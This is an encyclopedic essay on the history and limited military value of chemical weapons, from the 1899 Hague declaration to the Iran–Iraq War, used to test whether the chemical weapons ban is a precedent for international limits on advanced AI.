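# The low military value of chemical weapons and the expected strategic value of advanced AI

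## Chemical weapons, their prohibition, and the argument drawn from them

Chemical weapons are munitions and devices that harm people through the toxic effects of a chemical, such as mustard gas or a nerve agent. Armies used them on a large scale in the First World War. Almost every state has since joined a treaty that forbids making, holding or using them, and the states that declared stockpiles under it have destroyed what they declared. Few other weapons have been given up so widely, so people who want governments to restrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the ban as a precedent. Many scholars think it is a poor precedent because, in their view, armed forces gave up chemical weapons that had never been much use to them, whereas governments expect AI to bring large military and economic gains.

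### The agents

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the inspectorate that oversees the present treaty. Its guide, *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, sorts the agents by what they do to the body:

- Choking agents, such as chlorine and phosgene, make the lungs fill with fluid, so that the victim in effect drowns.
- Blister agents, such as sulfur mustard, burn the skin, eyes and airways; they injure many people and kill a small share of them.
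- Blood agents, such as hydrogen cyanide, stop the body's cells from using oxygen.
- Nerve agents, such as sarin and VX, block an enzyme that the nervous system needs, which overstimulates muscles and glands and at higher doses brings on seizures and paralysis.

The legal definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical or precursor, unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that fits that purpose. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine to treat water, but putting the same chlorine in a bomb is unlawful. Police may use tear gas domestically, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

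### From The Hague to the Chemical Weapons Convention

States first tried to ban gas before any army had used it at scale. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, which Russia had convened because it feared industrial armaments, they signed the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, promising not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The promise applied only to wars among the signatories, and it lapsed as soon as a state outside the declaration joined the fighting.

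The 1899 declaration on gas weapons covered only projectiles. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops released around 160 tonnes of chlorine from cylinders in their own trenches, hoping to break a stalemate, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the European Union's security studies institute (EUISS). The following month, a member of the House of Commons asked whether any convention forbade gas that arrived by other means. The minister conceded that the terms covered only projectiles, but said their purpose had obviously been to stop the spreading of gas by any method, according to Hansard (1915), the record of parliamentary debates. The 1899 conference had separately outlawed poison and poisoned weapons of every kind, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* notes,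 so the attack was at best arguably legal.

After the First World War, the victors forbade Germany to make or own chemical weapons, which raised the question of whether other countries should give them up too. The military advisers of the new League of Nations saw little reason to. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026), they held in 1920 that gas was cruel, but no more so than other common methods of warfare if armies used it only against combatants, and that limits on peacetime production would not prevent its use in war. League delegates were also starting to notice that many of the chemicals had ordinary commercial uses.

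At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee on chemical warfare thought the only practicable rule was to ban the use of gas against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegation rejected this and proposed a ban on all use in war, which the other powers accepted. France refused to ratify the treaty because of its provisions on submarines, so the ban never took effect.

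At a League conference on the arms trade, delegates adopted the substance of the treaty's wording, added bacteriological warfare, and on 17 June 1925 signed the *Geneva Protocol* (1925). The Protocol is barely a page long and has been in force since 1928; Zanders counts 146 parties as of April 2025. It prohibits using chemical and biological weapons in war but not developing, making or storing them, and it set up no inspections.

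The Geneva Protocol was also a contract, since the parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". If one side in a war used gas, the other could lawfully respond with gas. A party also remained free to use gas against an enemy that had not signed, or against colonial peoples and insurgents, who could not sign. Many governments stated this in formal reservations when they joined. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* describes the result as, in effect, a no-first-use agreement, under which states kept their arsenals.

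A treaty against possession took almost seventy more years. Negotiators worked on it for twelve of them, and progress sped up in the late 1980s after Iraq had used gas against Iran. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Conference on Disarmament adopted the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, governments began signing it in Paris on 13 January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to make, hold or use chemical weapons, which ends the old right to retaliate in kind. They must declare and destroy what they have, and let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check. Even after the stockpiles are gone, the inspectors must watch for new production among the world's many chemical plants.

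Eight states declared chemical arsenals. OPCW (2023) announced that on 7 July 2023 a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition, which completed the destruction of the 72,304 tonnes that states had declared. The Convention then had 193 members, and four states remained outside it. That total excluded undeclared weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, part of a chemical arsenal from the Assad years that had never been declared.

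### The argument

Despite these exceptions, advocates of international limits on AI would like to repeat this record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international control of the computing power behind AI, uses the Convention and its inspectorate, the OPCW, as one of its models. According to the proposal, chemical plants and AI infrastructure pose a similar problem because the same equipment serves both legitimate and catastrophic ends, and the OPCW shows that inspection and transparency can manage that problem.

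Critics of the analogy start earlier, with the reason states agreed to inspection at all. Their argument runs:

1. States gave up chemical weapons because those weapons had little military value, that is, they added little to a state's ability to win or deter wars.
2. States expect great military and economic value from advanced AI.
3. So the ban on chemical weapons is no evidence that states would renounce advanced AI.

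*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) comes close to stating the argument in this form. It compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions, the first of which is strategic value. Chemical and biological weapons score low on it because they are unreliable, hard to control and often worse than conventional arms. Nuclear weapons score high, but their value is purely military. AI has "extreme" military and economic value, and the two incentives reinforce each other. No state lost much economic growth by renouncing mustard gas, whereas a state that renounced advanced AI would expect to fall behind in productivity as well as in arms.

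The conclusion only removes the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent for restraining AI. Someone could accept it and still believe, on other grounds, that states will restrain AI. The first premise, that states gave up gas because it was a poor weapon, could be false even if gas was a poor weapon, since states might have held back from fear of retaliation or from revulsion. Forecasting that states will *not* give up AI requires more than the loss of a precedent. It requires a general rule about how a weapon's value affects the chances of a ban. There are two such rules in use, and they differ a good deal.

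The strong version of the argument is that states only ever ban useless weapons. The military historian Bret Devereaux (2020) defends it in *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, a post on his blog ACOUP. He rejects the account he learned at school, that civilised nations banned gas because it was horrible and that the same resolve could one day rid the world of landmines and nuclear weapons. He explains the ban by value over replacement, meaning how much better a weapon does a task than the best alternative at the same cost. Gas can kill, but an army has to choose between a ton of gas and a ton of high explosive, and he holds that high explosive is the better choice for a modern, well-trained army. He concludes that "the only way you ban weapons is after they are basically useless anyway". In his view, the great powers discard what they no longer need and may then enforce the ban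 on smaller states. By the same reasoning, he predicts that chemical warfare would return if someone invented an agent that defeated protective suits.

The weak version treats military value as one of two factors. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), argue that a state's desire for a ban depends on how it rates a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers cruelty to soldiers, indiscriminate harm to civilians, and the danger that the weapon will upset international stability or a government's hold on power. Military value tends to outweigh horribleness. They observe that nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but states keep them because they are so effective politically. They conclude that arms control is "most often successful for weapons that are not especially valuable", and the qualifier "most often" separates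 their position from Devereaux's. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law writing for the Hoover Institution, qualifies her claim in the same way. She credits the inspectors and the taboo around gas with much of the Convention's strength, but finds that efforts to ban a technology "usually" collapse when it becomes central to military power.

Devereaux was writing about landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, but if his rule is right and also covers AI, a ban on advanced AI is hopeless as long as great powers find AI useful. Accidents, campaigns and better inspection would not change that. A ban would have to wait until something else did the same work better.

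On the weak version, a weapon's danger counts as well as its military value. A government might therefore accept limits on advanced AI, even if it valued it highly, once it saw the technology as dangerous enough to its own population or authority. States can also weigh each use separately. Lamberth and Scharre regard a ban on all military AI as unworkable, and compare it to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization", but they think states might agree to prohibit some applications. It is hard to say how much room this leaves for limits, because their own leading example is nuclear weapons, which nine states still hold even though nobody disputes their horror.

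### A value learned in war and a value expected

Much of that discussion concerns AI in weapons, but the second premise covers advanced AI more broadly. Advanced AI means general-purpose systems, at or beyond the frontier of 2026, that can do much of the work of skilled people. The same system might write software for a bank and sift intelligence for a general staff. Superintelligence would be a further development of such systems, able to far exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

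A gas shell has a single purpose, and between 1915 and 1918 general staffs had ample opportunity to compare its performance with that of an ordinary shell. There is no comparable record for advanced AI. It is already useful in civilian work, but nobody knows what it would add in a war between great powers, and the largest gains that people attribute to it depend on systems that do not yet exist. The second premise is therefore about what governments expect, and they may expect too much or too little. Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2023 that many militaries perceived AI as "game-changing". They suspected that much of the rhetoric exceeded actual investment, and thought perceptions would become more realistic as militaries used the technology. They also warned that by then militaries might depend on it and be less willing to accept limits.

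The contrast between gas and advanced AI is real but incomplete, because states once had to guess at the military value of gas too. They had no experience of gas warfare when they signed the declaration of 1899, and Lamberth and Scharre count this among the reasons restraint failed when Germany turned to chlorine in search of a weapon that would win the war. The experience of the trenches did not settle the question for good, because aircraft were improving quickly. Zanders describes how, in the early 1920s, the air-power theorists Giulio Douhet and Billy Mitchell urged air forces to use gas, and some of their readers imagined raids that would kill city populations on a scale beyond anything in the First World War. In 1924 a League of Nations committee concluded that nobody had yet solved the problem of protecting civilians, and that a hostile neighbour with a large chemical industry could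 prepare in secret and gain an immense superiority by attacking without warning. The governments that signed the Geneva Protocol a year later still had to guess what gas would do to a city, although they knew what it had done to soldiers in trenches.

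## Why gas is a poor weapon against protected troops

Machine guns, tanks, aircraft and submarines all had their first large-scale use in the First World War, and the major powers kept all of them. Gas had just as large a trial, but armies used it in only a few of the roughly 200 wars of the next seventy years. *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection* (Meselson, 1990) gives the best-known explanation, attributing the difference mostly to the gas mask. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had campaigned against chemical weapons since the 1960s and wanted a ban, so he had a reason to play down their value, but he begins by granting that gas can be a very good weapon against unprotected people.

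### Quantity and weather

Although a drop of nerve agent can kill, an army needs a large amount to cause heavy casualties in the open, because nearly all of it drifts away or settles without touching anyone. Meselson estimated that it would take about a ton of sarin, or about five tons of mustard, to cause heavy casualties among unprotected people across one square kilometre of open ground. Devereaux, on ACOUP, makes a similar point with the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, in which members of a cult released sarin in packed trains, killing 12 people and injuring about a thousand. That setting was close to the worst possible for the victims. An army can't count on finding its enemy crowded into such a confined space, and losses of that size would not decide a battle.

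A ton of agent per square kilometre still compares well with ordinary shells. Meselson thought that, weight for weight, nerve agent or mustard could often match or beat high explosive against soldiers without masks. These agents could do far better against soldiers in foxholes or armoured vehicles, which stop fragments but let in air.

Wind, temperature, air stability and terrain commonly change the amount of gas needed by a factor of ten or more, so a bombardment that would devastate a position one morning might barely affect it the next. Gas also injures nobody below a certain dose, and a badly judged attack may not reach that dose anywhere in the target area, whereas a single explosive shell endangers anyone near it.

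The wind may also blow gas back onto the troops who released it. At Loos in September 1915, British troops released chlorine that lingered around their own trenches and injured more than 2,600 of them within three days. In *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, Mattox lists shifting winds, dangerous handling and complicated logistics among the reasons why great powers may have found gas more trouble than it was worth.

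### Masks and suits

Gas does most of its harm through the eyes and lungs, so a well-fitted mask removes most of the danger. A modern set of mask, overgarment, gloves and overboots gives what Meselson called essentially complete protection against all known agents. Nothing a soldier can wear protects as well against blast, fragments or flame. A ton of gas is therefore much less dangerous than a ton of high explosive to soldiers in full protection, although it is more dangerous to unprotected troops.

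Protection against gas came quickly in the First World War. British troops at first tied muslin or treated cotton pads over their faces, and by July 1915 they had a chemically treated hood that covered the whole head. The small box respirator followed in 1916. According to *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008), it protected effectively against most of the war's chemical agents because its makers could modify it to deal with new ones.

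The Germans seem to have adapted their tactics to the quality of their enemies' masks. *Franco-British Responses to Chemical Warfare, 1915–8* (Zoghlami, 2021) recounts that British troops faced no more gas clouds from cylinders once the small box respirator became standard issue in the summer of 1916. German units kept releasing clouds against the French, whose masks were less reliable, for almost another year. The last of those attacks, on 1 July 1917, caused 450 French casualties, of whom 136 died.

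Masks also reduced the threat of gas to cities, which had alarmed readers of the air-power theorists in the 1920s. Early in the Second World War, the British government gave civilians tens of millions of masks. According to Meselson, British and German specialists both then concluded that gas would injure fewer Londoners than the same weight of ordinary bombs. He warned that nerve gas in a populated area could kill far more civilians than soldiers if only the soldiers had protection.

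Protection is cheap by military standards. Devereaux priced an American mask with filters at about $270 and a suit at around $200, and put the total at $500 to $600 a soldier, less than his figure of $700 for a rifle. At $500 each, protecting 100,000 soldiers costs $50 million. He calls the arsenal that this equipment defeats "very expensive" but gives no price. An arsenal of 10,000 tons would cost less than the masks and suits only if its owner could make, load, store and guard each ton for under $5,000. If the opposing army had a million soldiers, protecting them would cost $500 million, and the break-even price would rise to $50,000 a ton.

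Those sums are incomplete for both defender and attacker. Protective suits wear out, and soldiers need time to train in them. But a state that plans to use gas must buy protection for its own troops as well as the weapons. Meselson observed that almost every modern military had bought gas masks, while only a few had acquired chemical weapons. Other considerations may also have influenced them, but this is the pattern we would expect if defence were better value.

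A new agent could make gas more effective against protected troops. According to Meselson, chemists in several countries had screened hundreds of thousands of substances since 1915 without finding any better than the nerve and blister agents already in the stockpiles. The nerve agent in the shells the United States was producing in 1990 was almost fifty years old. But GAO's *Chemical Warfare*, a 1986 report by the auditors of the US Congress, raised the possibility that the Soviet Union had new agents that would defeat American protective equipment.

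### What gas did in the First World War

Armies used about 100,000 tons of chemical agents in the First World War. Meselson attributes about 3% of the 15 million Western Front casualties to them. For the whole war, Fitzgerald counts more than 1.3 million gas casualties, including about 90,000 deaths. If these figures are roughly right, each ton of gas caused an average of about 13 casualties, including fewer than one death.

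Other published figures for the share of casualties caused by gas are much higher than 3%. Fitzgerald also writes that gas accounted for about 30% of all war casualties, but if his total of 1.3 million gas casualties is right, this share must be wrong, because 1.3 million is less than a tenth of the casualties on the Western Front alone. Zoghlami reproduces the French army's official figures, in which gas accounted for 15% to 22% of French casualties in each year from 1915 to 1918, although the figures for 1915 to 1917 were estimates.

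Part of the gap comes from how clerks counted men with more than one injury. In six French armies in the late summer and autumn of 1918, about 21% of the wounded had gas injuries, but only about 8% had gas injuries alone. Meselson's 3% may well be too low, but even on the French figures, conventional weapons caused the great majority of casualties.

Gas also killed few of the people it injured. Britain officially listed 180,983 soldiers as gassed, of whom 6,062 (3.3%) died, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. A 1935 American article claimed that 24% of US soldiers with bullet or shrapnel wounds had died, compared with 2% of gas casualties. Defenders of gas used such figures to present it as humane, but the official statistics left out whole categories of victims.

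The averages also hide large differences in death rates. Most British gas casualties came from mustard, which injures many more people than it kills, and most of the victims had masks. In five German attacks with clouds of chlorine and phosgene in 1915 and 1916, before British troops had their best respirator, 24% of the British casualties died. In one of these attacks, which hit trenches crowded with men coming on and off duty, the share was 46%, according to Zoghlami's figures.

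A weapon can be effective even if it kills few of the people it injures. According to Fitzgerald, American gas casualties spent an average of six to nine weeks away from the front, depending on the agent. Colonel Harry Gilchrist, who wrote the US Army's 1928 comparative study of casualties, argued that a weapon that wounds has more strategic value than one that kills outright. Mattox reports that Gilchrist estimated each wounded man occupied four or five other people.

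How gas compares with high explosive therefore depends on whether one counts deaths or injuries, which probably explains why Devereaux and Meselson disagree. Devereaux writes that artillery casualty figures from the war show "very clearly" that a ton of high explosive was more effective than a ton of mustard. Meselson compared German ammunition purchases with British casualties for 1917 and 1918 and found that gas and explosive shells were about equally effective at causing casualties.

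High explosive was far more effective than gas if one counts only the dead, but only about as effective if one counts everyone put out of action. Devereaux cites no figures, so it is hard to know which measure he meant. Elsewhere in the same post he claims only that gas was no more effective than an equivalent amount of high explosive, and Meselson could agree with that.

Meselson's version is better supported, though he drew it from the two years most favorable to gas, when mustard was new and few soldiers had clothing that kept it off their skin. American records make gas look even more effective, but a 1926 study by the US Army's medical department attributed most of the recorded gas casualties to malingering. The case against gas does not depend on Devereaux's stronger claim. Even if a gas shell and an explosive shell injure the same number of people, the explosive shell is more useful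 because it can also wreck guns, vehicles and fortifications.

The number of people gas injured was a poor guide to how much it helped win battles. A 1959 Johns Hopkins University study for the US Army, which Meselson cites, found that armies had used gas mainly against troops in fixed positions. When men left their trenches to attack, machine guns and explosive shells stopped them.

French casualties in 1918 also show that gas was more effective when the front was static. According to Zoghlami, gas caused 3% of casualties in one group of armies during the rapid retreat of March and 8% during that of June, but 40% in April and May, when the fighting around Kemmel in Flanders had stalled.

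For roughly a year after July 1917, Germany was the only side with mustard gas, but Meselson found no evident effect on the course of the war. The official British history was a little too harsh in concluding that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose", since the enormous explosive bombardments at the Somme and Passchendaele also achieved little. Generals valued gas largely as harassment, because it could keep an enemy in masks for hours even when it injured nobody. By the Armistice, gas filled about half of Germany's artillery shells, and all the main armies planned to use more in 1919.

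### What protection costs the wearer

The best military argument for gas has rested on this harassment ever since. Between the wars, its advocates mostly promised casualties. But in the 1960s, influential studies for the US Army concluded that gas would injure far fewer trained and well-equipped troops than conventional weapons would. Its supporters then had to argue, Meselson explains, that gas would slow an enemy down.

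Masks and gloves make it harder to see, talk and handle equipment, and the overgarment traps body heat. Wearing the full American outfit over a normal uniform was like raising the air temperature by 10 degrees Fahrenheit (nearly 6 degrees Celsius). In hot weather, soldiers risked collapse unless they rested often, avoided hard work or opened the suit.

Soldiers with a job to do are also tempted to take the mask off. In March 1918 a British officer questioned 384 men injured by mustard gas shelling, and over 44% admitted removing their masks at intervals during the bombardment. Some had been careless, but Zoghlami writes that others had to shout orders, correct gun sights, use a telephone or treat the wounded.

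The strongest evidence for this argument comes from *The Effects of Wearing Protective Chemical Warfare Combat Clothing on Human Performance* (Taylor and Orlansky, 1991), a review for the US Department of Defense of more than a decade of trials. Heat seriously impaired the performance of troops in protective clothing, under some conditions within an hour, and many tasks suffered even when heat was not a problem. Crews were worse at detecting targets and shot less accurately. In most of the endurance studies, many crews stopped functioning because members withdrew from the trial.

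In one exercise, apparently with platoon-size units in 1983, battles lasted 82% longer under simulated chemical conditions. Attackers lost 3.99 soldiers for every defender lost, up from 2.40, and Army doctrine treated the higher ratio as unacceptable. A defender who could raise the attacker's relative losses by two-thirds just by forcing troops into protective suits would have a good reason to use gas.

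A later, larger exercise in the same series produced different results. The series began in 1983 with squads and platoons of mechanised infantry and reached tank-heavy battalions in March 1988 (Meselson, *Combined Arms in a Nuclear and Chemical Environment*, 1989). Meselson analysed the 1988 results in *Ground-Force Performance in Chemical Protective Posture in a Battalion-Size Field Exercise* (1991).

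Two forces fought forty engagements at Fort Hood, Texas, in temperatures of up to about 29°C. In half of the engagements, one force faced simulated gas attacks. The troops had no special preparation, and 91% of survey respondents had never taken part in a chemical course.

| Measure | Ordinary uniform | Full protection |
|---|---|---|
| Planned attack, battalion | 52 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Planned attack, company | 51 minutes | 48 minutes |
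| Hasty attack, battalion | 52 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Hasty attack, company | 31 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Defence, battalion | 33 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Defence, company | 32 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Movements that evaluators rated adequate | 93% | 81% (includes units in masks without gloves) |

Attacks took no longer in full protective gear. Companies made hasty attacks faster, which probably reflects chance or differences between the engagements. Defensive operations took about a fifth longer, and units moved around the battlefield somewhat less well. The brigade commander reported that his units soon found they could operate quite well in suits in mild weather, and that closed tank hatches had hampered them more than the suits did.

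These results have weak points. The battalion times for hasty attacks come from three engagements in each condition, and "adequate" is a generous standard. Meselson also reported on companies and battalions but not on platoons and gun crews, because he judged that larger units affect the outcome of a battle more directly. Any difficulties that smaller units had would be less visible in his figures.

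Even so, the two bodies of evidence are compatible. Protective clothing hinders individuals, and Meselson accepted that it seriously weakens units that work hard on foot in hot weather or have little training. A mechanised force in mild weather seems able to cope with much of this burden, partly because its soldiers ride in vehicles. American tanks supplied their crews with cooled, filtered air. Taylor and Orlansky found that training also helped, as long as heat was not a serious problem.

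The 1988 exercise also gave gas an advantage it might not have in war, because only one side had to endure it. If both armies had chemical weapons, both would probably end up in protective suits.

Mathematical models have not provided better evidence than the exercises. A large 1975 study for the Department of Defense predicted that chemical attack would severely reduce the effectiveness of protected units. But according to its own final report, which Meselson quotes, no troop test or field experiment then available supported the prediction.

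### Gas and the modern system

Slowing the battle down also hurts the army that uses gas if that army depends on speed. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle coined the term "modern system" for the way the most capable armies have fought since the end of the First World War. Devereaux uses the term a little more broadly.

The system is a response to industrial firepower, which can destroy any trench or massed formation that gunners can find. Troops survive by spreading out, hiding and using the terrain. When they attack, some pin the enemy down with fire while others move around the enemy's position. Small units have to do this without waiting for orders, so besides vehicles and radios, the army needs good junior leaders and senior officers willing to trust them. A successful attacker keeps moving faster than the defender can organise a response, until the defence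 collapses.

Persistent gas hinders an army trying to break through enemy lines. Mustard can keep ground dangerous for hours or days, so an army that fires it at the enemy's front line and then breaks through has to cross that ground or go round it. Devereaux points out that even a defending army wants to counterattack, so it does not want to block its own routes. Nerve agents that disperse quickly leave less behind, but he says they are expensive and hard to store, and the enemy would still have protective suits and sealed vehicles.

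But armies sometimes want to close off ground. German troops used mustard gas to do this when defending in 1918, and many armies lay mines even though mines also restrict their own movement. So inconvenience to the user cannot be the whole reason armies gave up gas. The availability of protection probably matters more. Troops with good suits can cross contaminated ground, though slowly and uncomfortably, while no clothing makes it safe to walk through a minefield.

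### Value over replacement

The comparisons with high explosive and mines are examples of value over replacement, Devereaux's measure of how a weapon compares with the best alternative that uses the same resources. Those resources include the guns, lorries, aircraft and crews that deliver the weapon, because they could be carrying something else. A weapon can therefore do real damage and still have negative value over replacement, as gas does against protected infantry. A lorry that brings gas shells to the front could have brought explosive shells that would injure more of these soldiers.

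Gas might be more useful where delaying the enemy is valuable in itself, as it is at ports, ammunition depots and air bases. These places cannot move, and an army depends on people there working fast. This was a serious concern in the 1980s. GAO reported that, according to Department of Defense assessments, most American forces could survive a first chemical attack, but the Navy's shore establishment might not.

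The United States developed the Bigeye bomb for this kind of target. Aircraft would have used it to spread VX, a persistent nerve agent, on enemy runways that other bombs had cratered. Repair crews would have had to work in masks and suits, which would have slowed them, particularly in warm weather.

Meselson compared what each side would have to commit. Each mission would have sent at least one valuable aircraft and its crew into heavily defended airspace, where they might well have been lost, and would have kept them from other work. The defender could make up for the delay by assigning more labourers and machinery to the runway, both relatively cheap and plentiful on home territory. He concluded that the exchange was highly questionable and might sometimes favour the defender. That judgement was never tested in war, and it would be weaker if the attacker had missiles to spare or the defender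 was short of repair crews. By 1990 Bigeye seemed unlikely ever to enter production.

The large Cold War stockpiles are harder to explain if gas has little military value. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept tens of thousands of tons of chemical agents long after the American studies of the 1960s. Meselson acknowledged that institutional factors in military procurement must be part of the explanation, but he did not examine them. Devereaux thinks the Americans were looking for a use for a weapon they already owned, but he says he knows less about Soviet thinking. A stockpile may also have been worth keeping to deter an enemy from using gas first, even if its owner saw little use for gas on the battlefield.

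The value of gas also depends on what else an army has. An army with accurate artillery, guided bombs and well-trained troops has very good alternatives to gas. A weaker army may have only crude bombs and poorly aimed shells, and gas can be more effective than these if the enemy has no masks.

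## Where chemical weapons did help: the Iran–Iraq War and later conflicts

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, after the leaders of Iran's recent revolution had executed or dismissed thousands of its professional soldiers. By mid-1982 Iran had recovered almost all its territory, but its leaders rejected a ceasefire because they wanted to punish Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president. The war lasted another six years, during which Iraq used gas on a scale no army had approached since 1918.

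Asadzade (2024), in *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*, calls gas "arguably decisive" in the Iran–Iraq War, while accepting that chemical weapons have rarely changed the course of a war. Meselson, writing in 1990, thought gas had made little difference in the conflict. If Asadzade is right, gas had great military value for at least one state.

### Stopping massed infantry, 1982–1987

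Iran had more men than Iraq and sent large numbers of poorly trained volunteers to attack in dense waves. According to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, Iraq's early chemical attacks, some of which used only tear gas, easily broke up these assaults because the Iranians had no protection and no training in what to expect.

Iraq began using mustard gas in August 1983. According to the CIA's declassified assessment *Iran-Iraq* (1986), heavier mustard attacks that November played an important part in stopping an Iranian offensive. On 17 March 1984 Iraq dropped bombs filled with tabun, the first time any army had used a nerve agent in a conventional battle. Iraq usually aimed first at the Iranian front line, to disrupt an attack as it began, and then at troops gathering farther back. Casualties there strained Iran's medical evacuation and hindered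 its support units.

The method worked less well as it became familiar. In early 1986, Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula at the southern tip of Iraq. The CIA estimated that Iraq responded with at least 100 tons of chemical agent. Gas caused about 8,000 Iranian casualties in that season's offensives, but it did not stop the advance or make the Iraqi counterattack succeed.

The CIA blamed much of this on the Iraqis. They had released gas when the wind was blowing towards their own units, and in daylight, when the Iranians were more alert. Saddam had personally dictated tactics, which made his pilots anxious not to lose their aircraft. The pilots dropped their bombs from high altitude and often put too little agent on one spot to have much military effect. The agency doubted that gas would be a major factor in the outcome of the war.

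Iran's protection was also improving, though from a very low base. In 1984 it ordered 5,000 respirators from an East German company at $12 each, but received half-masks and goggles suitable for spraying paint. Masks bought earlier from South Korea fitted loosely and lasted 15 minutes in the field. Several days' stubble kept even a good mask from sealing, and *Iranian Chemical Casualties In The Iran-Iraq War* (Beuttel, 2018) says that many Iranians became casualties for this reason. By the middle of the war some troops carried injectors of atropine, an antidote to nerve agents, and United Nations experts who visited in 1986 and 1987 saw better protective measures. But Iran did not announce the start of its own mask production until April 1988, the month it lost al-Faw.

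### Counting the casualties

Estimates for individual attacks differ widely. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's weapons after the American-led invasion of 2003, gives the fullest list in its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004).

| Attack | Agents | Casualties, according to the Iraq Survey Group | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panjwin, October–November 1983 | Mustard | 3,000 | Several hundred in November (CIA) |
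| Hawizah Marsh, March 1985 | Mustard, tabun | 3,000 | 200, apparently none fatal (Beuttel) |
| Al-Faw, February 1986 | Mustard, tabun | 8,000 to 10,000 | About 8,000 in February and March, including a second offensive (CIA) |
| Umm ar-Rasas, December 1986 | Mustard | Thousands | Five deaths (Beuttel) |
| Majnoon Islands, June 1988 | Mustard, nerve agent | Hundreds or thousands | 60 killed and 4,000 wounded, an Iranian claim (Beuttel) |

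The sources must disagree partly because they counted different things. A soldier with sore eyes who returned to his unit the next day might appear in one total and not in another.

Beuttel, a former US Army intelligence officer, estimates that gas caused 45,000 to 55,000 military casualties over the whole war, or between 4% and 5% of all Iranian combat casualties. A 1991 CIA report quoted in The Vindicator estimated 50,000.

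The number of deaths is less certain. An Iranian official said in 1996 that gas had "martyred" 25,000 soldiers. Beuttel suspects that someone typed an extra zero, because 2,500 deaths would match figures Iran had released before. It would also mean that about 6% of the victims died, close to the rate in the First World War. Of 400 gas patients at a Tehran hospital in early 1986, 11 died. Hospital records leave out soldiers killed by nerve agents on the battlefield, so they probably understate the danger, but they make the death rate above 50% implied by 25,000 deaths very hard to believe.

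Iraq later declared that it had used about 1,800 tons of mustard, 140 tons of tabun and over 600 tons of sarin. Dividing Beuttel's total by that tonnage gives about 20 Iranian military casualties per ton, compared with about 13 casualties per ton in the First World War. The calculation leaves out Kurdish and civilian victims, and all the inputs are rough. Still, the improvement is small, given that Iraq had nerve agents and was attacking troops with few working masks. Iraq's poor tactics may be much of the reason it was not larger.

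### The offensives of 1988

Iraq used almost two-thirds of its chemical weapons in the last 18 months of the war. According to the 1991 CIA report, it now hit Iranian staging areas before an offensive could begin, and made mass strikes with nerve agents part of its own attacks. In August 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Iraqis’ Use of Poison Gas Stirs Fears of Proliferation* reported that defence experts believed field commanders could, by that summer, order the use of gas without going to the supreme command.

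Until then, Iraq had used gas mainly for defense. A fast-dispersing agent can also help an attacker. Experts in the same article estimate that attacking troops may be able to enter the target area without masks after as little as 30 minutes. The attacker can put mustard gas on the enemy's rear, where it will keep hindering reserves and supplies, and leave the front line clear for an advance.

Between April and July 1988 Iraq attacked at al-Faw, Shalamcheh, the Majnoon Islands and Zubaidat, using gas liberally each time. It retook al-Faw in 36 hours, and within four months it had recovered everything it had lost since 1983. Beuttel writes that Iranian troops panicked under gas at al-Faw and Majnoon and abandoned their positions, and he thinks Iran's own training had made the panic worse. The Revolutionary Guards had filmed the victims of an Iraqi chemical attack on the town of Halabja and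 shown the film to recruits. The film was supposed to make them hate Saddam, but it left them with an exaggerated idea of what gas could do.

By April 1988, at least one senior American official rated gas more highly than the CIA had in 1986. On 28 April, Charles Allen, the national intelligence officer for warning, told the director of Central Intelligence that there was growing evidence that gas had "contributed significantly" to the victory at al-Faw (Allen 1988, *Iraq -- Likely Increased Use of Chemical Warfare*). This was an early judgement, made within weeks of the battle. In August, the military analysts and diplomats who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times in Baghdad also called gas an important factor in that year's victories.

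### Halabja and the ceasefire

Halabja is a mainly Kurdish town in north-eastern Iraq, near the Iranian border. In March 1988, when Iranian forces were attacking the area with support from Kurdish rebels, Iraqi aircraft bombed the town with mustard and nerve agent and killed about 5,000 people. It was the largest chemical attack on a civilian area in history. Many of the victims had sheltered in basements, which protect people from explosives but collect gas because the vapours are heavier than air.

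Some American officials blamed Iran for part of the killing. In an update, the US Defense Intelligence Agency attributed most of the deaths to cyanogen chloride, a blood agent, and argued that Iraq had never used it but Iran had shown interest in it. That interest does not show that Iran had a cyanogen chloride weapon, and The Trench suggests that the accusation may have begun as conjecture. The Wilson Center's *Part I*, the first of three articles on Iran's chemical weapons programme, describes a deliberate Iraqi effort to blame Iran for the massacre, an accusation that some American intelligence officers and politicians repeated.

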